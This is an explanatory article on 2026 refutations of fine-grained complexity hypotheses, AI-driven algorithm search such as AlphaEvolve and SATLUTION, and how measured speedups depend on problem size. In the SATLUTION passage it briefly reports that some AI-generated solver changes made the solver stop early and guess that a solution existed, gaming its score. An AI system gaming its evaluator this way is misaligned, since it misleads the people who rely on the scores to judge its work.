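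All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. If the road from A to B is 4 km long, the road from B to C is 3 km and the direct road from A to C is 9 km, the shortest distance from A to C is 7 km. The textbook algorithm goes through the n points one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether a route through that point is shorter, which takes O(n³) time in total.

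3-SAT is the satisfiability problem with at most three alternatives per clause, as in the dress code example in the section on SAT solvers. The simplest algorithm tries all 2^n ways to set n variables. Researchers reduced this to about 1.618^n steps in 1985, 1.334^n in 1999 and 1.308^n in 2011. For 100 variables, the number of steps fell from about 10^30 to less than 10^12, but it still grows exponentially with n.

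### How failure became a hypothesis

In 1995 Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars showed that a group of geometry problems, such as finding three points on a line, are at least as hard as 3SUM. Anyone who failed to beat n² on one of them could now attribute the failure to the difficulty of 3SUM. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999, and a similar hypothesis for shortest paths followed in the 2000s.

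| Problem | Hypothesis | New running time in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | No algorithm has an exponent below 2 | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | No algorithm has an exponent below 3 | n^2.9995 |
| 3-SAT | For some c > 0, every algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps | 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) |

Under a strong version of ETH, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^n settings as clauses get longer. Bringmann's *Fine-Grained Complexity* matches dozens of everyday problems to the hypothesis that seemed to explain their difficulty. For instance, it matches comparing two strings by edit distance to the strong version of ETH, and comparing two trees to the shortest-paths hypothesis.

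The evidence for these hypotheses was mostly that people had tried and failed to refute them. William Gasarch, a complexity theorist, wrote down his reasons for believing them in about 2024 and published the draft after the refutations, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For P ≠ NP, he found the failures less convincing than the fact that a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He regretted that 3SUM had no such theorem behind it, only 15 to 20 equivalent problems, but he still believed the hypothesis.

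Most of his colleagues did too. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues including Vassilevska Williams, still called it central to the field in 2026. FOCS 2026, a leading theory conference, accepted a paper called *3SUM Is Really Hard*, a pun on its reduction from real numbers to integers.

There had been earlier signs that faster algorithms might be possible. The proved lower bound of order n² for 3SUM fails if an algorithm may examine weighted sums of six numbers instead of three. About n log² n such sums are then enough to solve the problem, not counting the work of choosing them. Faster algorithms were also found for special cases of shortest paths. *All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Few Weights per Node* (2025) beat n³ for networks in which each node has at most n^0.628 different edge weights, where the previous limit was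 n^0.384.

### Computing only some entries of a matrix product

Alman and Vassilevska Williams use older reductions to tackle both 3SUM and shortest paths. Both problems convert into Exact Triangle, which asks whether a network with a number on each link contains a triangle whose three numbers add up to zero. Exact Triangle then converts into a problem without numbers on the links. This network has N nodes on the left, N on the right and a much smaller number, D, in the middle. The task is to decide, for certain left–right pairs, whether some middle node is linked to both.

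Matrix multiplication answers this, because each entry in the product of an N×D matrix and a D×N matrix can count the middle nodes that one pair shares. But the task needs only about one entry in every √D. Computing these one at a time takes N²√D steps, while fast matrix multiplication computes the whole product in slightly more than N² steps. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than writing down the whole product would take.

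It starts from a small case of Schönhage's discovery that computing unrelated matrix products together can take fewer multiplications than computing them separately. Multiplying a column of 3 numbers by a row of 3 takes 9 multiplications, and multiplying a row of 4 by a column of 4 takes 4. Schönhage's identity does both with 10 instead of 13, apart from error terms that turn out to be harmless. Applying the identity to blocks within blocks gives a tree with ten branches at each level and the actual multiplications at the tips.

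The new idea is to skip every branch that contributes to no wanted entry. An entry that uses the second product at m levels depends on 10^m tips, whereas computing it directly takes only 4^m multiplications. The algorithm still saves time because most tips contribute to many entries and it computes each tip only once. With 19m levels, the wanted entries need so few different tips in total that the running time falls below N².

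The algorithm lowers the exponent of Exact Triangle by 0.0017, but the reduction from 3SUM preserves only half of this saving and the one from shortest paths only a third, which partly explains why their exponents are still 1.9992 and 2.9995. The reductions were designed to prove hardness, and preserving any saving was enough for that. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they already have slightly better but more complicated versions. With an exponent of 2.9995, the improvement for shortest paths in a network of a million points is less than 1%.

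Coppersmith had already used Schönhage's identity in 1982 for the matrix algorithm that the new one modifies. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had also tried to skip unneeded work, using the Coppersmith–Winograd identities and others, without success. An Anthropic employee had given the company's model cryptographic constructions to check and improve, which relied on a problem related to 3SUM being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, in one session with no human input.

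### A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT

OpenAI published its refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released an independent one within days. Both algorithms count the settings that satisfy a formula. For the dress code, the count is 2, since a shirt without a tie is allowed with or without a hat.

*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) calls the technique the tensor-network method. A tensor network represents a problem as a set of nodes, each with a small table of allowed values. An edge between two nodes carries a value that both tables use. Merging two nodes combines their tables and sums over the values they shared. Once all the nodes have merged, the single number left is the count. However, the tables can grow exponentially during merging, doubling for every bit on the edges that leave a merged node.

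*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) outlines how Anthropic's algorithm controls this growth. The algorithm is recursive, and each level squares the number of nodes while lowering the exponent per bit by a constant factor. Its running time on a formula with m clauses is therefore 2^O(m/√(log m)). Squaring m doubles its logarithm, so going from a thousand clauses to a million lowers the exponent per clause by about 29%, and lowering it by another 29% requires a trillion clauses.

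A formula with n variables can have far more than n clauses. The algorithm first splits such a formula into many formulas with few clauses each. This step, called sparsification, adds the extra log log n factor in the table.

The new running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, which is enough to refute ETH. But the exponent shrinks very slowly as a fraction of n. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are in base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.90n for a billion, compared with 0.39n for the algorithm of 2011. Lance Fortnow, who writes Computational Complexity with Gasarch, expects no version ever to beat the clause-learning solvers people use.

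### Which lower bounds survive

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) disputes a *WIRED* headline that, after the refutation, called decades of research "irrelevant". It proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^c) steps for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms divide the exponent only by a slowly growing factor, so they don't contradict the hypothesis.

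Most old results need only slight changes under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. One example is the problem of finding a tour that visits every node of a planar network once. A known reduction converts a formula of size s into a planar network with about s² nodes. If an algorithm found tours in 2^(N^0.49) steps for N nodes, it would solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which the hypothesis rules out. ETH gave a limit with √N in the exponent, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis gives one with N raised to any power below ½.

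The older hypothesis is too weak to give bounds with logarithmic factors in the exponent. For example, consider the problem of choosing one node from each row of a k×k grid so that all the chosen nodes are linked to one another. Trying every choice takes 2^(k log k) steps (with logarithms in base 2), and ETH implied that the exponent couldn't grow more slowly than k log k. The older hypothesis rules out only exponents of the form k^c, where c is a constant below 1. Stefan Szeider has proposed making the lost bound a hypothesis of its own. Molter instead recovers several such bounds from a standard assumption about how quickly the difficulty of finding k mutually linked nodes grows with k.

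Other conditional lower bounds were wrong. Problems equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths, including tree edit distance with general costs, can now be solved faster through the reductions that link them. The 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP this way. Fortnow points out that the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2^n steps because converting it to 3-SAT creates too many variables.

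Many lower bounds have lost their support without being refuted. The strong version of ETH is also false, but no one has found a faster algorithm for the orthogonal vectors problem, which theorists used to derive a limit of about n² for edit distance. The best known running time for finding three points on a line is also still O(n²), since a reduction from 3SUM cannot turn a faster 3SUM algorithm into a faster one for points.

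P ≠ NP remains unproved, and ETH's failure is little evidence for or against it. According to Fortnow, even subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than every fixed power of n. He wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026) that he still believes P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to live to see a proof.

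### The Unique Games Conjecture

One famous conjecture about hardness turned out to be true. A set of clocks with constraints such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A" is an example of a unique game, so called because each constraint lets you work out one clock's time from the other's. If all the constraints can hold together, you can easily find the times by guessing one and deducing the rest. If only 99% can hold, a single false constraint can spoil many deductions.

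In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that for any small ε, given enough possible values per clock, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which a share 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from games in which at most a share ε can. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. Quanta Magazine reported the next day that three computer scientists had rushed to publish a milestone result of their own because of rumours about the proof.

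The proof settles how well fast algorithms can approximate many problems. One such problem is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. Nobody improved on this guarantee in 31 years, and the conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can unless P = NP. The long stall did indicate a limit here, although that limit depends on the unproved statement that P ≠ NP.

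### Earlier surprises

Long stalls had also ended before AI systems took part. The table lists five cases. Computational Complexity's *Complexity Year in Review* (2025) covers the two from 2025.

| Year | Problem | Previous bound | New bound | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Graph isomorphism | 2^O(√(n log n)), 1983 | 2^((log n)^O(1)) | 32 |
| 2020 | Approximate travelling salesman tours | 1.5 times the shortest, 1976 | 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶ | 44 |
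| 2022 | Maximum flow in sparse networks | about m^1.5, 1998 | almost m | 24 |
| 2025 | Shortest paths from one point | m + n log n, 1984 | m log^(2/3) n | 41 |
| 2025 | Memory needed to simulate t steps | t / log t, 1970s | √(t log t) | about 50 |

Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks of n nodes are identical apart from the names of their nodes. László Babai's algorithm replaced a power of n in the exponent of the running time with a power of log n. Maximum flow is the problem of finding how much can pass through a network with m links of limited capacity. In 2021 researchers lowered the exponent of m in the running time for sparse networks from 1.5 to 1.497, an improvement that looked as marginal as the one for 3SUM. A year later, Li Chen and colleagues lowered it almost to 1. The order of growth can hardly fall further, because an algorithm has to read all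 m links.

When detours are never shorter than direct routes, the bound for travelling salesman tours has barely changed since its first tiny improvement. The size of a first improvement is therefore weak evidence of how much further improvement is possible.

The apparent limit on finding shortest paths from one point came from a theorem about sorting. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm visits the points in order of distance, so it also sorts them, and sorting n points by comparisons takes on the order of n log n steps. But the problem requires only the distances, and Ran Duan and colleagues found a way to compute them without fully sorting the points, which is faster when the network has few links.

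### How much a long stall proves

These examples cannot show how often a stall marks a true limit, because in most of them the stall ended. Many other stalls continue; for example, the best running time for 4SUM, which asks for four numbers instead of three, still has an exponent of 2. OpenAI's model solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it attempted.

Counting the hypotheses settled in 2026 is also misleading. Gasarch counted himself right on one of four, the Unique Games Conjecture, but a single algorithm can refute a hypothesis about running times, while confirming one requires a lower bound on all algorithms, which researchers usually cannot prove. Lower bounds are somewhat easier to prove in restricted models. In November, for example, Anthropic proved that computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, as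 theorists had long expected.

The number of failed attempts can also exaggerate the evidence for a limit, because failures on related problems are not independent tests. Both 3SUM and shortest paths reduce to the triangle problem behind the new 3SUM algorithm. Specialists therefore considered the triangle problem especially hard, since a fast algorithm for it would also solve problems that had resisted decades of work. But the same reductions meant that one such algorithm was enough to solve them all.

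As with integer multiplication, the neatness of a bound was a poor guide to whether it was final. Gasarch writes that nobody believes 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶ is the final answer for travelling salesman tours, and Nathan Klein, one of its discoverers, expects 4/3. Judged by neatness, the exponents of exactly 2 and 3 for 3SUM and shortest paths were ideal candidates for final answers. Goemans and Williamson's 87.8% is optimal if P ≠ NP, even though it comes from minimising a trigonometric formula and looks improvable.

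The length of a stall matters less than how much people or machines searched during it. In October, Gasarch wrote that he would start to believe 9/4 was optimal for matrix multiplication if nobody improved it within 23 days, since AI had made research so much faster. He has also asked whether ten years without an AI solution would show that known techniques cannot solve a problem, and answered "probably not", because AI may never try every combination of existing ideas and companies may lose interest. The 3SUM algorithm supports his caution. Its main ingredients had been available since 1982, and two leading experts had looked for a similar method and missed it.

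## What AI search has gained in well-tuned code and small algorithms

The algorithms of October 2026 came from models that worked out new proofs. Since 2022, other AI systems have improved algorithms more simply, by generating many candidates and testing each one. Most of their gains are modest, but several of the improved algorithms are in everyday use, unlike the new 3SUM algorithm.

### Propose, test, keep the best

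The best-known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program. A language model then changes some of the better programs so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the best ones join the pool for further changes (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve also keeps the programs varied, for example by developing several groups separately, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

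Mature problems suit this loop because computers can score proposed solutions exactly. A scheme for multiplying matrices either gives the right answer or doesn't, and its multiplications are easy to count. Decades of earlier work also provide a strong baseline.

The search loop cannot account for anything the evaluator leaves out. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

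### Small matrix products

AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind presented in 2022, treated the search for matrix multiplication schemes as a game. Each move subtracted the contribution of one multiplication from the tensor that represents the whole matrix product, and the aim was to reach zero in as few moves as possible. Trying every scheme is infeasible. One of the project's leaders told Quanta Magazine (2022) that even for 3×3 matrices there are more possible algorithms than atoms in the universe.

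Multiplying two 4×4 matrices with two rounds of Strassen's method takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to use 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method using 48 for complex numbers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents this as an improvement on Strassen's 1969 algorithm, although Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024.

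A scheme with complex coefficients is unattractive for real matrices, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon removed this drawback in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* by changing the coordinates of AlphaEvolve's scheme so that all its coefficients became ordinary fractions. Epoch AI lists finding a scheme with 47 multiplications for complex numbers as an unsolved problem in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum.

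The count of 48 multiplications leaves out additions. The version with the fewest operations in the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* also uses 204 additions and similar steps, or 252 operations in total, while the textbook method needs only 112. The scheme can therefore save time only when the entries are large blocks. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, applying it recursively five times takes 255 million multiplications, 10% fewer than Strassen's method.

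Rounding errors didn't count either, as a participant in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* pointed out. On one standard measure, the error bound grows as n^3.585 for Strassen's method but as n^4.085 for the 2025 scheme with fractions. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) lowered the second exponent to 3.605 in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, but their version uses more additions.

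A simpler search, which uses no language model, has improved many other formats (combinations of matrix sizes). Suppose a scheme adds the product ab to output x and the product ac to output y. It can replace ab with a(b + c) and subtract ac from x without changing either output. After many random changes of this kind, called flips, two multiplications sometimes become similar enough to merge into one.

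Flips reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices from 97 to 93 in 2025, a larger percentage gain than AlphaEvolve's for 4×4. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, March 2026) reported improvements to 79 of 680 formats, found with software that also runs on a 12-core laptop. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, June 2026) improved 207 formats, partly by combining smaller schemes more efficiently. Many of these formats had probably received little attention before, so the number of improvements is weak evidence about how much further 4×4 can be improved.

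Searches like these can find better schemes but cannot prove that none exists. Language models have begun to help with such proofs too, as in *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (2026).

### Sorting short and long lists

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. Its routine for sorting three items used 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five used 42 instead of 46. AlphaDev's routines became part of LLVM's C++ standard library.

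Sorting became up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. A long sort spends most of its time splitting the list and uses the short routines only for the last small pieces.

Even the 70% probably overstates AlphaDev's own contribution. The library's new branch-free routines replaced ones that contained branches, but programmers had used branch-free sorting since at least 2004. The programmer Cassio Neri later wrote a routine for three items that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's.

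### Google's data centres and training code

Data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of one resource, such as memory, while its processors are still partly idle, as VentureBeat explains. AlphaEvolve found a simple scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time.

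AlphaEvolve's largest gain in Google's 2025 announcement was a speedup of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models. It came from changing low-level instructions that compilers had already optimised heavily. Google DeepMind notes that engineers don't usually edit this code by hand.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports later results. In Google's Spanner database, AlphaEvolve cut the data written to storage per request by 20%. Outside Google, the logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve routing by 10.4%, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its molecular models about four times faster. AlphaEvolve also saved engineers time by finding better rules for what to keep in a cache in two days, a task that had previously taken people months.

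### SAT solvers and numerical libraries

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended the loop from single files to whole SAT solvers. Its system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. Over 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote them. In each cycle, an 800-node cluster tested the new version on the competition's 400 instances in about an hour.

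The best version solved 347 of the 400 instances from the 2025 competition, none of which were used to develop it. That year's winner solved 334 on the same machines, so the number of unsolved instances fell by 20%, from 66 to 53. Competition winners from 2011 to 2021 reduced the number of unsolved instances by 4–6% a year, though on different instances. At that rate, a 20% reduction would have taken about four or five years.

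SATLUTION improved quickly in the first 5 to 10 cycles, then more slowly. It took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances. Its changes included more compact data structures, an existing tool for breaking symmetries and better ways of switching between strategies. All extend clause learning rather than replace it.

The choice of score affected the solvers SATLUTION produced. At first it was rewarded mainly for the number of instances solved, and it got better at formulas with no solution. After the team added the competition's penalised average running time to the score, it concentrated on formulas with a solution. Human-written rules also mattered. In an early trial without them, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. Some changes made a solver stop early and guess that a solution existed.

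*AlgoTune* (Press, Amos and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 154 tasks in ordinary numerical code, such as compressing files and factorising matrices. A model repeatedly edits, times and checks its code until it uses up a fixed budget, and according to Epoch AI, the fastest correct version counts. The resulting programs were on average 1.58 times as fast as reference code that often came from popular libraries such as SciPy. Press and colleagues found no new algorithms among them, only surface-level optimisations. General-purpose libraries have to handle many kinds of input, which leaves room to speed up code for one narrow task.

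### Where the gains are largest

| Task | System | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in data centres | AlphaEvolve | Google's previous rule | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| Sorting over 250,000 items | AlphaDev | C++ library | about 1.7% faster |
| Multiplying 4×4 complex matrices | AlphaEvolve | 49 multiplications | 2% fewer |
| SAT Competition 2025 | SATLUTION | 2025 winner | 4% more instances solved |
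| Multiplying 4×4 matrices where 1 + 1 = 0 | AlphaTensor | 49 multiplications | 4% fewer |
| Multiplying a 3×4 by a 4×7 matrix | AlphaEvolve | 66 multiplications | 4.5% fewer |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | AlphaEvolve | earlier optimised routes | 10.4% better |
| Data written by Spanner | AlphaEvolve | Google's previous rule | 20% less |
| Matrix routine for training Gemini | AlphaEvolve | Google's previous code | 23% faster |
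| FlashAttention | AlphaEvolve | compiler-optimised code | up to 32.5% faster |
| Sorting very short lists | AlphaDev | C++ library | up to 70% faster |
| 154 numerical tasks | AlgoTune's agent | mostly library code | 1.58 times as fast |
| Training a model at Klarna | AlphaEvolve | company code | twice as fast |
| Molecular models at Schrödinger | AlphaEvolve | company code | about 4 times as fast |

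The gains tend to be smaller where people had already done more work. They are below 5% on small matrix products and SAT solving, which specialists had studied for decades. Google's production routines mostly improved by 10–35%, and the gains of twofold or more came from individual companies' code. FlashAttention is widely used, but it fits this pattern because engineers had left its lowest layer to compilers.

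The choice of measure explains part of the pattern. A 23% gain on one routine cut total training time by 1%, and a 70% gain on very short lists fell to 1.7% on long ones. SATLUTION's 4% gain would be 20% if the table counted unsolved instances instead.

### Missing failures and weak baselines

Companies choose which results to announce. The largest factors in the table come from Google DeepMind's 2026 list, which the company describes as a collection of AlphaEvolve's "most significant impact to date". The list gives no details of the old code at Klarna or Schrödinger, so a fourfold speedup could mean that the search was very good or that nobody had tuned the program before.

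A few reports do include the attempts that brought no improvement. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, tried 54 matrix formats. They improved the record on 14, matched it on 38 and fell short on 2. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Some of these improvements were tiny. For example, the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593. Yu and colleagues also list the failures in SATLUTION's main run, where 11 versions crashed on some instances, 4 failed correctness checks and 9 became significantly slower.

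### Tuned programs and new proofs

The results of autumn 2026 look very different from those in the table. The choice of problem alone does not explain the difference, because two results on matrix multiplication, published within weeks of each other, also differed greatly. AlphaEvolve helped Dupont and colleagues lower the bound on ω very slightly, while OpenAI's model lowered it to its final value.

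The search method explains much of the difference. AlphaEvolve was only tuning the laser method, and tuning could not have got past that method's barrier. A search loop also needs scores that reward partial progress, but a partial proof of the untwisting lemma would not have lowered the bound at all. For 3SUM and the Fourier transform, an evaluator that timed programs would have rejected the new algorithms because they are slower than the old ones at every practical size.

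Stronger models probably mattered as well. The AI models that Li consulted in the spring could not prove an equivalent of that lemma. But OpenAI's model may also have used far more computation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a stronger model.

A model's strength seems to matter less inside the search loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can use freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Searches based on flips use no language model.

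The two approaches can also complement each other, because a new proof often leaves much to tune, as in the contest to improve OpenAI's Fourier transform.

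## How the measured gain depends on problem size

The gain from AlphaDev's sorting routines shrank as lists got longer, while the speedup from a better order of growth keeps rising with input size, so a speedup is hard to interpret without the input size.

### Speedup as a function of n

Suppose an algorithm that takes n log₂ n steps replaces one that takes n². Then

speedup(n) = n² / (n log₂ n) = n / log₂ n

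The gain is about 100-fold for a thousand items, 50,000-fold for a million and 33-million-fold for a billion. A company that made this switch once and then moved from lists of a thousand items to lists of a million would record a 500-fold rise in efficiency without any new algorithm. Sherry and Thompson therefore calculated their improvement rates at several input sizes.

The same arithmetic gives much smaller numbers for most of the results of autumn 2026. The table ignores constant factors.

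| Change | Speedup | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² to n log₂ n | n / log₂ n | 100 times | 50,000 times | 33 million times |
| Matrix multiplication, exponent 2.3712 to 2.25 | n^0.1212 | 2.3 times | 5.3 times | 12 times |
| 3SUM | n^0.0008 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n^0.0005 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Fourier transform, contest record | (log₂ n)^0.00302 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

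The speedup for 3SUM reaches a factor of 2 only at n = 2^1,250. For the Fourier transform, n would need more than 10^99 digits for the speedup to reach that factor. If the constants were equal, even an algorithm that reached the proved minimum of about n√(log n) would be only about 5.5 times faster than the standard transform at a billion samples.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that earlier work had sped up 3SUM only by polylogarithmic factors, meaning powers of log n. For a billion numbers, though, a single factor of log₂ n is about 30. If constants were equal, an algorithm that saved one such factor would be faster than the new one until n reached about 2^17,600. The new algorithm would therefore be slower at every size that could occur, even though it ranks first by order of growth.

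### Crossover sizes

Constant factors matter most when the exponent barely changes. If a new algorithm saves a factor of n^δ but its constant is c times as large, it breaks even at

n = c^(1/δ)

For 3SUM, 1/δ is 1,250. If the new algorithm's constant is twice the old one's, the crossover size is 2^1,250. If it is ten times as large, the crossover size is 10^1,250. For the crossover size to be below 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, the new constant could be at most 16% larger than the old one.

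Lowering the order of growth can also make the constants worse. To get their extra saving on the Fourier transform, Yao and Liu multiplied the circuit by itself 11,640 times instead of 7,760. At a billion samples, that saving is about two parts in 100 million. They acknowledge that such a large power affects the hidden constants.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* calculates the problem sizes at which that algorithm's proved running time starts to beat those of the best known alternatives. It counts only the largest term in the running time, so the true crossover sizes are larger than the calculated ones.

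| Problem | Crossover size as published | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Counting solutions, one clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses | 2^417 clauses |
| Counting solutions, 4.26 clauses per variable | 2^552,042 clauses | 2^10,766 clauses |
| 3-SAT in general | 2^(2.2 trillion) variables | 2^(8.6 billion) variables (estimate) |

OpenAI's algorithm is even further from practical use. Stefan Szeider calculates that its main version is the same as exhaustive search on problems with fewer than about 2^(10.9 billion) variables.

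The paper also gives a lower limit of about 2^6,000 variables for a class that it calls grid algorithms. These algorithms arrange the nodes of a tensor network in a grid and merge whole rows or columns, as Anthropic's does. The limit follows in three steps:

1. With K nodes, the exponent of the running time is at least 1/log₂ K for each bit that the nodes share.
2. Anthropic's way of converting a formula into a network creates about 1,270 shared bits per variable. The best known algorithm takes about 2^(0.41n) steps, so a grid algorithm can win only if 1,270 / log₂ K is below 0.41. That requires log₂ K to be above about 3,100.
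3. The conversion needs at least K² variables to produce K nodes, which gives about 2^6,200, or roughly 2^6,000.

This limit covers only grid algorithms that use Anthropic's conversion on general 3-SAT formulas, and it ignores the smaller terms in the running time. The figure of 1,270 bits is an estimate, and a more efficient conversion would lower the limit. The limit does not apply to OpenAI's algorithm, which is outside this class. It also does not apply to formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables, which is why the table can contain a crossover size of 2^417. The result is therefore a method barrier, and a different subexponential algorithm could still have a much smaller crossover size.

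### Why programmers use Strassen's method but not its successors

Strassen's method for multiplying matrices has a low crossover size because it starts saving work after a single round. Counting additions as well as multiplications, the textbook method takes 2n³ − n² operations. One round of Strassen's method, with the textbook method for the seven half-size products, takes

7 × (2(n/2)³ − (n/2)²) + 18(n/2)² = 1.75n³ + 2.75n²

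One round of Strassen's method on n × n matrices takes as many arithmetic operations as the textbook method at n = 15, and about 12% fewer at n = 1,024. On real machines, Strassen's method usually becomes faster only when n is in the hundreds or thousands, because its extra additions move a lot of data through memory and the textbook routines are very well tuned. Programs that use Strassen's method typically apply it for a few rounds, then switch to the textbook method for the smaller blocks.

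The methods behind the later records have no such low-overhead first step. The laser method discards most of the products it creates, and its savings outweigh this loss only after many levels of nesting, when the matrices are far too large to store. It also needs extra work to remove the error terms. At n = 10,000, lowering the exponent from Strassen's 2.8074 to 2.3712 would give a speedup of about 56 times if the constants were equal. A successor is therefore slower at that size if its constant is more than about 56 times Strassen's.

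### Gains that grow with compute in machine learning

An algorithm's advantage can depend on size even if the algorithm has no formal order of growth. For example, Stockfish 17's lead in efficiency over Stockfish 14 was larger in 60-second games than in 10-second games. Neural networks show a similar effect over a much wider range.

Researchers measure the efficiency of training a language model by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach a given loss, a score that is lower when the model predicts text better. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency by this measure rose about 22,000-fold in total from 2012 to 2023.

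Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model at a time, such as its optimizer or its way of encoding word positions. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. If the gains multiplied, the total, including the change of architecture, would be 21.7-fold, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold. The total rose to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000, when they added published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word.

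They then tested whether the gains depend on scale. They trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. With C operations of training, the loss above an estimated floor of 1.9 was

- 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for LSTMs
- 86.2 · C^(−0.093) for transformers

To match an LSTM trained with C operations, a transformer therefore needs operations in proportion to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its advantage grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at one loss and 29-fold at a lower loss that took the LSTM about 100 times as much compute to reach.

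For most other inventions, the gain did not grow with scale. When the team replaced four newer components of the transformer with older ones, the exponent hardly changed (0.089 instead of 0.093). The other change that mattered more at large scale was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 recipe, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured larger models too strongly, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe corrected this.

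At 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the extrapolated gains were 352-fold from switching to transformers, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6-fold from everything else, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes, transformers and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, although part of their benefit already exists at small scale. At 10¹⁶ operations the total gain was only about 20-fold, so it is nearly 170 times larger at the 2023 level.

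These totals are very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives total gains from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and tuning them better might narrow the gap.

### Replies and newer experiments

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that scale matters but objects to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude from a single set of experiments. It also points out that AI capabilities had recently improved in a year when training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

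In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with every combination of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is again well below the product of the separate gains.

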